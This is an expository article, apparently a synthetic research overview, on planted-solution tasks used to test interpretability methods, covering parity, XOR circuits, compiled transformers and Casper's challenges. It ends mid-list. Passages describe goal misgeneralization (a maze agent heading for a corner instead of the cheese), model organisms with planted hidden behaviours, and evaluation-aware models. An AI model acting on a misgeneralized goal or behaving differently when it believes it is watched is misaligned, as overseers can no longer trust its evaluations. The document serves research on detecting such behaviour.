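# Planted-solution tasks as calibration for claims that a model has learned the intended goal

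## What planted-solution tasks are and which claim they check

A planted-solution task is a test in which the experimenter knows in advance what a machine-learning model computes, or which goal it pursues, because they put it there. Researchers use such tasks to measure how often a method for identifying a model's algorithm or goal is right, before relying on it for models whose goals are unknown. The claim being checked is usually some version of "this model has learned the goal we intended". Developers tend to support this claim with test scores, which are not enough to establish it.

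In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to find cheese in a maze. The mazes varied, but during training the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers then placed the cheese at random, the agent went to the upper right corner instead. A developer who had tested the agent on a thousand new mazes with the cheese in that corner would have seen excellent scores, because going to the cheese and going to the corner produce the same path in those mazes.

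### What is inside a model

A neural network is a function made of layers of simple arithmetic, with many adjustable values called weights. In training, a program compares the network's outputs with the correct ones on many examples and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Reinforcement learning replaces the correct outputs with a reward, a number the program assigns to what the agent does, and adjusts the weights towards actions that get more of it. Both methods select weights by the network's results, without inspecting how the network produces them. The intermediate numbers the network computes for a particular input are its activations, which change from one input to the next even though the weights stay the same.

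Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. Every layer reads these vectors and adds its own result to them, so the running sum, the residual stream, works as a memory that earlier layers write and later layers read. Layers of two kinds alternate. Attention layers consist of several heads, which move information between positions in the text, while multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers transform the vector at each position separately. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, write the work of one head on an input x, with one row per token, as

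A = softmax(x W_QK xᵀ), output = A x W_OV.

The matrix W_QK determines which positions the head reads from, and W_OV determines what it copies from there. An MLP layer computes σ(xW₁)W₂, where σ typically replaces negative numbers with zero.

Interpretability researchers describe these computations in terms of features and circuits. A feature is a variable that the network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations. A circuit is the subset of components and connections that carries out a given computation. Methods for finding features or circuits are called white-box methods because they need access to weights or activations. Black-box methods use only inputs and outputs.

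### Three claims

"The model has learned what we intended" can mean three things. One is the function claim, that the model returns the intended output for every input in a stated range. Ordinary testing supports this claim about as well as the test inputs represent that range.

The algorithm claim is that the model reaches those outputs by the intended steps. Different procedures can produce the same outputs, so correct outputs don't establish this claim. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports two procedures in small networks trained on addition modulo 59, where numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock face. Both procedures place each number on a circle. The "Clock" procedure adds the angles of the two inputs a and b, which requires multiplying their coordinates, and gives each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)), where w sets the spacing of numbers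 around the circle. The "Pizza" procedure averages the two points and works out which slice of the disc the midpoint falls in. Its score has an extra factor, |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, so it is weak when the two inputs are nearly opposite each other. When the experimenters isolated a single circle in a network with constant attention, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance in the output scores and the Clock formula for about 75%.

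That looked settled until Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues re-examined the published networks in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025). They analyzed all the neurons that respond to one circle as a group, and found the same flat disc in the supposed Clock network as in the Pizza network, with two dimensions explaining over 99% of the variance in each. Both networks also showed the dependence on a−b that was meant to identify Pizza. They conclude that the networks run one algorithm. The two research groups therefore disagree about the mechanism even though they fully agree on the function, and they have no known answer to check against because nobody planted the mechanism.

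A model can also predict accurately using a mechanism that nobody would endorse. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted trajectories well, even for solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet. The forces implied a nonsensical law of gravitation, which varied between slices of the data. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the original set-up split coordinates into 7,000 unrelated bins. With continuous coordinates and noise added in training, their transformers fitted ellipses to the whole past path, as Kepler did. When the experimenters shortened the stretch of the past that the model could see, it learned to represent forces instead, as Newton did, even though the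 prediction task was the same.

The goal claim is that the model pursues the intended goal in situations unlike those of training. This claim is false of the maze agent. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which the agent stays competent in the new environment but earns little reward because it appears to optimize something other than the reward it trained on. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, stress that this can happen even when the designers specified the goal correctly, so checking the specification does not rule it out. Sometimes the intended goal is itself incomplete. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, so training never separated colour from shape. When they then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

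In principle, the goal claim is only the function claim over a wider range of inputs, but nobody can run that wider range in advance, and a developer may be unable to stage the situations that matter most. This is why there is interest in examining the model's internals. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability could evaluate models more fully than benchmark scores do, provided its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. The argument begins with "if we trusted interpretability", and planted solutions are a way to test how far a given method should be trusted.

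### Five places to plant

A planted solution is a function, algorithm, feature set, reward or behaviour that the experimenter put into a task or model and therefore knows. The ground truth is the known answer used to score a method's output. Experimenters plant solutions in the labels, the weights, the activations, the reward or the fine-tuning data, and the choice greatly affects what they can be sure of afterwards.

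Labels are the easiest part to plant. The experimenter picks a rule, computes the right answer for every input and trains a network on the result. The experimenter then knows how the labels were produced, but not what the network does with them. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of ground truth: the features that determine the label, and the features that influence the trained model, which may have learned a spurious correlation. The paper measures the second kind by intervention. The importance of a component S of an input x, such as the wings of a drawn bird, is the change in output when S is removed, f(x) − f(x without S). This shows which parts of the input matter to the model, but not how the model uses them.

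Writing a model's weights directly gives the most certain knowledge of its mechanism. A compiler such as Tracr turns a human-readable program into a working transformer, so the mechanism is exactly what the program specifies. However, the resulting models are less realistic. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *INTERPBENCH* that most weights and activations in compiled transformers are zero, quite unlike those of a network trained with gradient-based methods.

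Researchers can also build artificial activations without a network, by adding up chosen directions in chosen amounts. They can then check a method meant to find features, such as a sparse autoencoder (a network trained to rewrite activations as a sparse sum of learned directions), against a complete list of the right answers. The list is exact for the artificial vectors, but activations in real networks may be built differently.

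The experimenter knows the exact formula for the reward, but the maze shows that this settles little about the agent. In a small enough world, one can compute the best behaviour for the reward instead of training an agent, which removes the doubt about whether training worked. Even then, a different reward might have led to the same behaviour. This is a problem of identifiability, meaning that the evidence does not single out one answer.

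*Pando* (2026), a benchmark for interpretability methods, plants random decision trees in language models by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on a smaller set of examples. Each model is trained to answer yes or no according to a rule the experimenter knows exactly. The rule is kept out of the prompt, though including it would be simpler, so that a method can't succeed by reading it there. The experimenter still has to check that the model follows the rule, because fine-tuning doesn't guarantee that the model learns what the trainer intended, whereas a compiler sets the mechanism directly.

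Even when a model has learned the planted behaviour, how it was trained affects how easily a method can find that behaviour. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared many variants of model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a particular behaviour so that methods can be tested on them. How legible a behaviour was depended strongly on the training objective, the behaviour itself, the architecture and how the training data were made. Much of the variation remained after controlling for how strongly each model showed the behaviour. A method's score on fine-tuned models therefore depends on how the behaviour was planted as well as on the method.

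### Scoring a method

Suppose an experimenter has ten models, plants a goal in five of them and leaves the other five clean. A method gives each model a suspicion score between 0 and 1.

| Models | Suspicion scores |
|---|---|
| Planted | 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.40 |
| Clean | 0.70, 0.50, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 |

If the experimenter flags every model that scores above 0.65, the method detects three of the five planted models, a hit rate of 60%, and wrongly flags one of the five clean ones, a false-positive rate of 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 raises the hit rate to 100% and the false-positive rate to 40%. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lax. The area under the curve (AUC) equals the chance that a randomly chosen planted model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Here the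 planted model scores higher in 22 of the 25 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.88, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

The same arithmetic works when the items are single runs of one model. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a planted marker in a language model's output as the true label for whether the model believes it is being evaluated. Each method uses activations from before the marker appears, and its AUC measures how well it separates runs that later produce the marker from runs that do not.

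An AUC doesn't show how a method performs at a particular threshold, so a method with a respectable AUC can still raise too many false alarms to be usable. The clean models matter as much as the planted ones, since a method that flags every model has a perfect hit rate. Many clean models are needed, because a method with a true false-positive rate of 45% would pass five of them without a false alarm about one time in twenty. None of these numbers alone gives the probability that a flagged model has the goal in question, which also depends on how common such goals are.

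### Where the idea came from

Planting is much older than interpretability. *From Near to Eternity*, a 2017 physics paper on puzzle-like test problems, notes that researchers in various fields have studied test instances with planted solutions for decades. Planting is useful in combinatorial optimization because judging a solver on a hard problem requires knowing the best answer, which is hard to find. Hen, Job and colleagues (2015), in *Probing for quantum speedup in spin glass problems with planted solutions*, needed such problems to compare a D-Wave quantum annealer of up to 503 qubits with classical algorithms. Their problems consist of spins s, each +1 or −1, and couplings J between pairs, and the solver must find the spins that minimize the sum of all the terms J s s′. They first chose the answer at random, then laid loops across the graph of spins. On each loop they set every coupling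 to −s s′, which makes the planted spins optimal, and then flipped the sign of one coupling so that no arrangement of spins could minimize every term in the loop at once. The planted spins still minimize the sum over each loop, so they minimize the total, and no exact solver is needed to confirm it.

Hen and colleagues note that the planted answer may not be the only best one. A solver that returns a different arrangement with the same energy has also solved the problem, but comparing its answer with the planted spins alone would mark it wrong. Scoring a guess about an agent's goal only against the reward the experimenter wrote can lead to the same mistake.

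Planting can also leave detectable side effects. In a standard problem of theoretical computer science, the experimenter tosses a coin to decide whether to hide a clique, a set of points all joined to one another, in a random graph, and an algorithm must say whether one is there. If the clique is large enough, its members have more connections than other points, so an algorithm can succeed by counting connections and detecting this side effect of the planting. Szablewski and colleagues raise a similar concern about fine-tuned language models, where standard ways of adding a behaviour after the main training often left it easier to find than more realistic ones did.

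Statisticians have a version in which a teacher draws hidden values, generates data from them and gives the data to a student, who tries to recover the values. Zdeborová and Krzakala (2015), in *Statistical physics of inference*, use it to ask whether the data contain enough information for recovery, and whether any efficient algorithm can recover the values. In many large problems, there is a range of data sizes where the data contain enough information but recovery is still very hard. When a method fails on a planted task, the cause therefore needs to be investigated, because the method may be poor or the evidence it was given may have been insufficient.

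Interpretability researchers first used known answers to test feature attribution methods, which mark the parts of an input that mattered to an output. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted objects such as dogs into photographs of scenes such as bamboo forests, 100,000 images in all, and trained one classifier to name the object and another to name the scene. To check that the planting had worked, they tested both classifiers on scenes without the objects. The object classifier fell to 9.7% accuracy, which is chance for ten classes, while the scene classifier scored 95.5%, slightly better than before. An attribution method that highlights the dog when explaining the scene classifier is therefore making a false positive. In a further test, they added a dog-like patch that left a classifier's output almost unchanged. Most of the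 methods, in over 80% of images, gave the patch much more weight than the background it covered. Two of the simpler methods, GradCAM and the plain gradient, did best.

Yang and Kim argued that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones, and *Pando* makes the same argument for its decision trees. Yang and Kim did not claim that a method that passes will work on ordinary photographs. The inference from failure is sound only if the planted task is easier, which seems a fair assumption for label-planted images. Compiled transformers, which extended the idea from inputs to mechanisms, are simpler than trained networks but also stranger, and a method designed for trained networks could fail on them for that reason.

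The experimenter in such a study therefore has to choose what to plant, plant it, and check that the planting worked, as Yang and Kim did by deleting the objects. The experimenter then scores the methods on both clean and planted models, and tests whether the scores hold for models made in other ways. These steps must come before any conclusion from a score about a model whose goal is unknown. The simplest thing to plant is a function whose correct output the experimenter can compute for every input.

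## Planting a function: parity and the limits of knowing only the answer

*Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) introduces the parity function with the example of a light bulb wired to 40 switches, only three of which do anything. Flipping any one of those three changes the state of the bulb, whatever the positions of the others. An observer sees all the switches and the bulb on many occasions and has to work out which three matter. Parity is a standard hard case in learning theory and a convenient function to plant.

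Formally, the input x is a string of n coordinates, each +1 or −1. The experimenter picks a hidden set S of k coordinates and labels each string with their product:

χ_S(x) = ∏_{i∈S} x_i

The label is +1 if an even number of the coordinates in the hidden set S are −1, and −1 otherwise. The (n,k)-parity problem is to recover S from random labelled strings.

Parity suits calibration because the answer is a set, which makes a method's output easy to score, and because no part of the set predicts the label on its own. If someone knows only two of three hidden coordinates, the third is still equally likely to be +1 or −1, so they guess the label correctly half the time. A partly correct set therefore doesn't improve a learner's accuracy, although an experimenter who knows S can still give a method partial credit for naming two of the three. A method is also unlikely to name the right set by luck,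 since with n = 40 and k = 3 there are 40·39·38/6 = 9,880 possible sets.

Identifying one of 9,880 sets takes log₂ 9,880 ≈ 13.3 bits of information, and each label supplies at most one bit. The parity of a wrong set agrees with the true label on a random string with probability ½, so it matches all the labels on m random examples with probability 2⁻ᵐ. After 20 examples, the expected number of wrong sets that match every label is 9,879/2²⁰, or about 0.01. Twenty labelled strings are therefore almost always enough to determine S, and a computer can find it by trying every set. When a method is given more data than this and fails to identify S, the experimenter knows that the data were sufficient and can look for another cause.

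### What training adds to the problem

Neural networks need far more than 20 examples, because gradient descent doesn't try sets one by one. It relies on the gradient, an estimate of how a small change in each weight would affect the average error, and for most parities this estimate is nearly uninformative. Edelman and colleagues turn this into a bound that combines four resources. Let r be the number of weights, T the number of steps, τ the size of the errors in the gradient estimates and δ a probability of success. If

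rT / (τ²δ) ≤ ½ · C(n,k),

where C(n,k) is the number of possible sets, then for some parity the first T steps carry no information about the target, with probability at least 1 − δ. A trainer can escape the bound with a larger network, longer training, more data (which makes τ smaller) or more luck, and can trade one against another. In their experiments, wider networks succeeded with smaller datasets.

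Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, showed that ordinary networks learn parities using close to the theoretical minimum amount of computation. They trained fifteen configurations of small networks on strings of 10, 20 or 30 coordinates, where the parity depended on two, three or four hidden coordinates. For every combination, at least 5 of 25 runs reached 100% accuracy on 8,192 test strings with at least one of the four learning rates tried. The claim that the networks in those runs learned the function is therefore fairly safe, since a network with an error rate above about 0.04% would probably have made at least one mistake on the test.

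In most of these runs, accuracy stayed near chance for a long time and then rose abruptly. Two results suggest that the network was not searching at random until it hit on the answer. A random search is as likely to succeed on the first attempt as on any later one, but Barak and colleagues saw no success near the start in a million runs. The length of a run also depended mainly on the initial weights, and much less on which examples the network received.

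Their explanation is that the gradient is larger for the hidden coordinates from the start of training. For example, suppose two of five coordinates are hidden, and a single neuron adds up all five inputs with weight 1 and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. If training rewards the neuron for an output that correlates with the label, the gradient on each weight, averaged over all 32 strings, has size 3/16 for the two hidden coordinates and 1/16 for the other three. The two largest gradients therefore identify S, even though this neuron can't compute the parity. Barak and colleagues call the difference a Fourier gap. For a neuron like this with n inputs, the gap shrinks roughly as n^(−(k−1)/2), so a learner needs on the order of n^(k−1) examples to distinguish it from noise. Their proof for a full network covers only even k and a particular choice of starting weights. When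 k is odd, the relevant terms cancel by symmetry unless the neurons have bias terms, which are constants added to their inputs.

This progress is visible in the weights but not in the accuracy curve. Barak and colleagues tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training. It grew steadily through the plateau, and it looked different when they trained the same kind of network on random labels. An experimenter can therefore score a white-box method on how early it identifies S, and can use the networks trained on random labels as clean models to measure its false-positive rate. The right answer during the plateau is less obvious. A method that identifies S then is correct about where training is heading, but the model doesn't yet compute the parity, so a claim that it has learned the function would be false.

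A network can also have perfect training accuracy before it has learned the rule. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) trained networks with 1,000 hidden neurons on a fixed set of 1,000 examples of the (40,3) parity. The networks soon fitted all the training examples but remained at chance on new ones. Much later, accuracy on 100 test strings jumped to 100%, a delayed improvement called grokking. To see what had changed inside the networks, Merrill and colleagues removed neurons one by one, starting with those with the smallest incoming weights, and recorded how few they could keep without changing any prediction. Before the jump, the predictions depended on a large part of the network. Afterwards, six neurons were enough in three of the five runs and eight in the other two. The neurons in this subnetwork had been largely inactive while the network was memorizing,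 and their weights grew rapidly just before the jump.

A method for finding circuits can be scored here on whether it recovers the small subnetwork, and on whether it notices the change from one subnetwork to the other. The count of active neurons needs only the training inputs, so it offers a check on generalization that doesn't use test data. But it doesn't settle which algorithm the neurons run. Eight is the size of a network with one neuron for each of the 2³ = 8 settings of the three hidden coordinates, and Merrill and colleagues also constructed a version with six. They suggest that the trained networks use a variant of one of these, while presenting this as speculation. A four-neuron solution exists as well. Let X be the sum of the three hidden coordinates, and let σ again replace negative numbers with zero. Then

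1 + 2σ(X−1) − σ(X+1) − σ(−X−1)

equals the parity for every setting: X = 3 gives 1 + 4 − 4 − 0 = 1, for example, and X = 1 gives 1 + 0 − 2 − 0 = −1. None of the five runs found it. Gradient descent therefore reached the planted function without reaching its smallest implementation, and an experimenter who had assumed the four-neuron version as ground truth would have marked correct findings as wrong.

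In one setting, theory predicts the weights themselves. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) study networks with one hidden layer whose neurons raise a weighted sum of the inputs to the power k. A network's margin is how far the correct label's score exceeds the other label's on the worst input, with the overall size of the weights held fixed. They prove that if a network has at least 2^(k−1) neurons and attains the largest possible margin, each active neuron gives nonzero weights of equal magnitude to all the coordinates in S and zero weight to the others. A network that they trained by gradient descent on ten coordinates, four of them in S, approached the predicted margin and showed this pattern.

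For such a network, the coordinates that determine the label are exactly the ones that influence the model. If an attribution method highlights a coordinate outside S, the experimenter can count this as a false positive, whereas an ordinary network might have learned to use that coordinate. But the theorem requires an unusual activation function and an unusual measure of weight size, and trained networks only approach the maximum. With an ordinary network, the experimenter would have to inspect the weights or test each coordinate before using S as the answer key for what the model uses.

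### When the solver does not know the rule

In all these experiments, the people analyzing the network knew the answer, which makes it easier to choose a method that works and to stop once it gives the expected result. Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, removed this advantage in February 2023 by publishing two trained networks as a challenge and keeping their labelling rules secret. Contestants had to recover each rule and give a mechanistic explanation with evidence. Casper complained that researchers usually picked models and tasks on which their methods were likely to succeed, and he wanted a problem that the solvers had not chosen.

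The first network sorted images of handwritten digits into two classes, and agreed with the secret rule on about 96% of the test images. In *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges EIS VII*, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023) first plotted the activations of a layer of 200 neurons near the output along the two directions of greatest variation. The images formed a V, with one class at the corner and the other along the two arms. For each neuron, they then generated an image that strongly activated it. Many of these images looked like a 1, and many others looked like a 1 with black and white reversed. A particular 1 that Casper had supplied as a hint lay at the far end of one arm of the V, and its inverse lay along the other.

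They concluded that the network gives one label to images that are very similar to the hint or to its inverse, and the other label to everything in between. Their formula for this matched the network's output on 96.2% of images. They judged that 48 neurons detect the hint, 31 detect its inverse, and the other 121 are useless. They tested this with causal scrubbing, which replaces each neuron's activation with its activation on a different image that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. If the hypothesis is right, the output should not change. When they did this to all the neurons at once, about 93% to 94% of the labels stayed the same.

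Casper later revealed in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* that the actual rule used the distance between an image and the hint, summed over pixels. Small and large distances received one label and middling distances the other. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had instead used the sum over pixels of the image multiplied by (hint − ½), which gives nearly the same rule. Where a hint pixel is 0, an image pixel x contributes x to the distance, and where it is 1, the image pixel contributes 1 − x. For a purely black-and-white hint, the distance is therefore a constant minus twice Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's sum. A benchmark that compared formulas symbol by symbol would have marked their correct answer wrong.

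Casper called this a clear win for interpretability but regretted giving the hint, because someone else had used it to find the rule by playing with the model, without looking inside it. Recovering a planted rule is evidence for a white-box method only if the rule is hard to recover without one.

The second network was a one-layer transformer that labeled pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 112 as 0 or 1. The rule behind the labels added up points for two curved inequalities, a term that cycled irregularly with the first number, and a condition on a straight line. The sign of the total determined the label. The network was right on 98.6% of the 12,769 possible pairs. In their post, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn reported that two directions in the residual stream carried most of the information, and that the MLP layer roughly computed whether both exceeded a threshold. Under causal scrubbing, 94%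 of the network's labels were correct. But they didn't recover the rule, and argued that nobody could read it from the weights, because the network had never learned it and had mostly memorized the training pairs and interpolated between them.

Casper accepted the solution "with an asterisk". The planting had partly failed because the network computed a different function that usually agreed with the rule. A contestant scored on recovering the rule would have failed even after explaining the model well. Casper also concluded more generally that networks may often interpolate where interpretability researchers expect to find a program.

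That conclusion may have been premature. *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)* presents a rival account of the same network. In a grid of the pairs with one row for each value of the first number, each row follows one of six patterns, such as all 1s, or 0s followed by 1s. On this account, the network builds the patterns from a few simple pieces, such as "1s from some point rightwards". The summed contributions of four neurons, chosen by hand out of 1,024, reproduce 98.7% of the network's outputs. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn treated variation in attention as noise, since the network kept 92.9% of its outputs when they fixed every attention head to its average pattern. But the later analysis leaves two of the eight heads free and reaches 98.9%.

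The scores are too similar to show which account is right. With attention running normally, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's two directions reproduce 97.4% of the outputs, close to the four neurons' 98.7%. The later author also cautions that the proposed mechanism has not been independently validated. The planted rule is now known, but knowing it doesn't settle the dispute, because neither side claims the network computes it exactly.

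### How many explanations fit one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether such disputes can arise even when a network makes no errors and can be examined completely. They trained a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR perfectly. XOR returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, so it is two-bit parity with the bits written as 0 and 1. The network is small enough that they could list every candidate explanation of certain kinds and check each against the criteria that interpretability researchers use.

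Even XOR can be computed by different algorithms. One algorithm computes "a or b" and "a and b" and returns 1 when the first is true and the second is false. Another computes "a but not b" and "b but not a" and returns 1 when either is true. Both give the same results for all four inputs, but their intermediate steps differ. Méloux and colleagues looked for such algorithms in two ways, which correspond to the two main strategies in the field.

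One strategy starts with a circuit and then interprets it. They went through all possible subnetworks, deleted everything else and ran what was left as a network in its own right. They found 85 subnetworks that still computed XOR without error. For each of these, they worked through the neurons layer by layer and listed every logic gate that was consistent with the neuron's activations. A neuron that simply adds its two inputs shows how more than one gate can fit:

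| a | b | Neuron's activation | Counted as 1 if above 0.5 | Counted as 1 if above 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| | | Gate: | OR | AND |

The activations are the same in both readings, and only the cut-off differs. What later neurons compute can rule out a reading. If the network's output depended on this neuron and one other that also computed AND, then reading this one as AND would leave the inputs 00 and 01 indistinguishable, although XOR gives them different outputs. If a further neuron computed OR, both readings would remain possible. Spare neurons therefore leave more than one reading possible, and these choices multiply. Méloux and colleagues found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total. These figures are undercounts because they allowed each gate to occupy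 only one neuron.

The other strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network. They listed 56 formulas for XOR that a network of this depth could implement, and tested two of them in this example. For each, they tried assigning its intermediate steps to groups of neurons and checked the assignments with interchange interventions, which replace some activations with those from another input to test whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. They found 159 assignments that passed every test and had no larger version that also passed, including some for each algorithm. Passing every test therefore did not identify which algorithm the network used or where it was located.

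Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible even if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, and they count two circuits separately even if they differ by only one connection, so the 45,702 explanations are not all substantially different. For someone who only wants to know which algorithm the network runs, the more troubling result is that two different algorithms passed with perfect scores.

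When Méloux and colleagues repeated the experiment with many networks and widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one assignment. The circuit-first figures are lower bounds because the researchers skipped the densest subnetworks to keep the search manageable.

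Training one network on several tasks had the opposite effect. They fixed the width at three and trained networks to compute up to six logic gates in parallel. The number of explanations fell significantly as they added gates, up to four, and then showed no clear change. This fits the idea that spare capacity causes much of the ambiguity, since a network with more tasks has fewer neurons to spare for each. It gives some reason to hope that large models, which have many tasks, are less ambiguous than their size suggests. However, they also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone.

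### Whether one explanation is needed

Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic reply that explanations need only predict what a model does and help people control it. Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions, and physicists use both without trouble. Likewise, two explanations of an XOR network may be equally useful to someone who only needs to predict its output.

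This pragmatic reply is right about many uses of interpretability, but it is weak where developers need an explanation to cover situations they can't test. Explanations that agree on every input tested so far may still predict different behaviour on other inputs, or different results when someone edits the model. The reply works only where the explanations not yet ruled out agree about the cases of interest, and someone has to check that they do.

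The alternative is to tighten the criteria. Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a different theory. They see more promise in combining several kinds of test and in requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states, with a causal reason for whatever it leaves out.

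Later work shows that causal tests can be too easy to pass. These tests often use an alignment map, a reversible function that re-expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates, one of which is supposed to hold a variable of the algorithm. The experimenter swaps that coordinate between two inputs, converts the result back into activations and runs the rest of the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be any reversible function, then under fairly weak assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm. Roughly, if every input produces different activations, a sufficiently powerful map can perform the computation credited to the network. It can identify the input, compute the algorithm's variable and, after the swap, choose activations that lead to the required output.

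They confirmed this on language models with random weights, using a task of choosing the right name to complete a sentence. The models could not do the task, yet the maps reached 100% accuracy under interchange interventions. An untrained network is a useful clean model because any algorithm a method reports in it is a false positive.

Restricting the maps to linear functions blocks this proof, but the test can still mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) take a language model that chooses "is" or "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural, and imagine adding a neuron that records the subject's gender. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect the output. Suppose it is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and that a separate direction, which produces "are" when its value is above zero, has a value of −0.5 for singular subjects. A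 map that rotates these two coordinates by 45 degrees mixes them. Swapping one of the mixed coordinates from a "woman" sentence into a "man" sentence then raises the second value from −0.5 to 0.5, and the verb changes to "are", as if the model used gender to choose it.

Here the wiring shows that the apparent mechanism is false, no matter how high the intervention score is. Sutter and colleagues also found such spurious features in trained models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation.

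This ambiguity also appears in ordinary language models, not only in toy networks. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of selected neuron groups in models from three families as they answer questions in plain language. Alternative groups that were also sufficient were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

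The circuit an analysis finds can also depend on the analyst's choices. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven defensible choices and reports that the evidence about circuits isn't robust to them. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites earlier findings that paraphrasing the prompts can markedly change the circuit, and proposes a procedure that guarantees a stable result under limited changes to the dataset. Stability is useful, but a stable method could still return the same wrong circuit every time.

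*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also requires a circuit to be specific to its task. In some of its tests, removing one task's circuit hurt performance on an unrelated task about as much as removing that unrelated task's own circuit did. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific, but only a small fraction of the neurons recurred from one example to the next. One reason may be that a model handles different examples of a task in different ways. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) shows that a single circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour faithfully while combining several mechanisms, and proposes grouping the examples before looking for circuits.

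These criteria can eliminate bad explanations, but planted labels can't show whether the remaining explanation is right. A parity task can show whether a method finds the correct inputs and how often it reports irrelevant ones. To score a claim about the steps between input and output, the experimenter has to control the mechanism too, and the most direct way is to write the weights.

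## Writing an algorithm into the weights: compiled transformers

To write an algorithm into a transformer's weights, someone first has to describe it in terms of what the layers can do. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduces a small programming language for this, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language (RASP). Its variables are sequences with one value for each position in the text. Every program starts from two of them: `tokens`, the text itself, and `indices`, the positions 0, 1, 2 and so on.

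An elementwise operation computes each position's new value from the values already at that position, as an MLP layer does. For example, 3 × `indices` turns [0, 1, 2] into [0, 3, 6]. To move information between positions, a program uses `select` and `aggregate`, which together function as an attention head. `select` compares a value from every position (the key) with a value at the current position (the query) and marks the pairs that meet a condition. `aggregate` then averages another sequence over the marked positions.

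In an example from Lindner and colleagues, the keys are the indices 0, 1 and 2, the queries are 1, 0 and 2, and the condition is that the key is smaller than the query. The values to average are 10, 20 and 30.

| Query | Key 0 | Key 1 | Key 2 | Average of the marked values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (nothing marked) |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | (10 + 20)/2 = 15 |

A RASP program also shows how many layers and heads a transformer needs for a task. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers of the predicted sizes on eight tasks, such as reversing a string or sorting, using only inputs and correct outputs. The best run exceeded 99.5% accuracy on seven of the eight. But the attention patterns fully matched the program's on only one task, counting how often each token occurs. Even a transformer with one layer fewer than the sorting program needs sorted well, apparently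 by counting each token and exploiting the small alphabet. Training on a program's outputs therefore doesn't plant the program, even in a network of the right size.

### From program to weights

Weiss and colleagues' software worked out only the layout of a transformer. Tracr, the compiler by Lindner and colleagues, also produces the weights. Their main example program, frac_prevs, computes the fraction of tokens, up to and including the current one, that are "x".

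| Line of the program | What it computes | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| `is_x = (tokens == "x")` | 1 where the token is "x", 0 elsewhere | An MLP layer |
| `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)` | Marks the current position and all earlier ones | W_QK of an attention head |
| `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)` | Averages is_x over the marked positions | W_OV of the same head |

Tracr turns such a program into weights in six steps.

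1. It builds a graph with one node for each operation. In frac_prevs, `tokens` feeds is_x, `indices` feeds prevs, and both results feed the final average.
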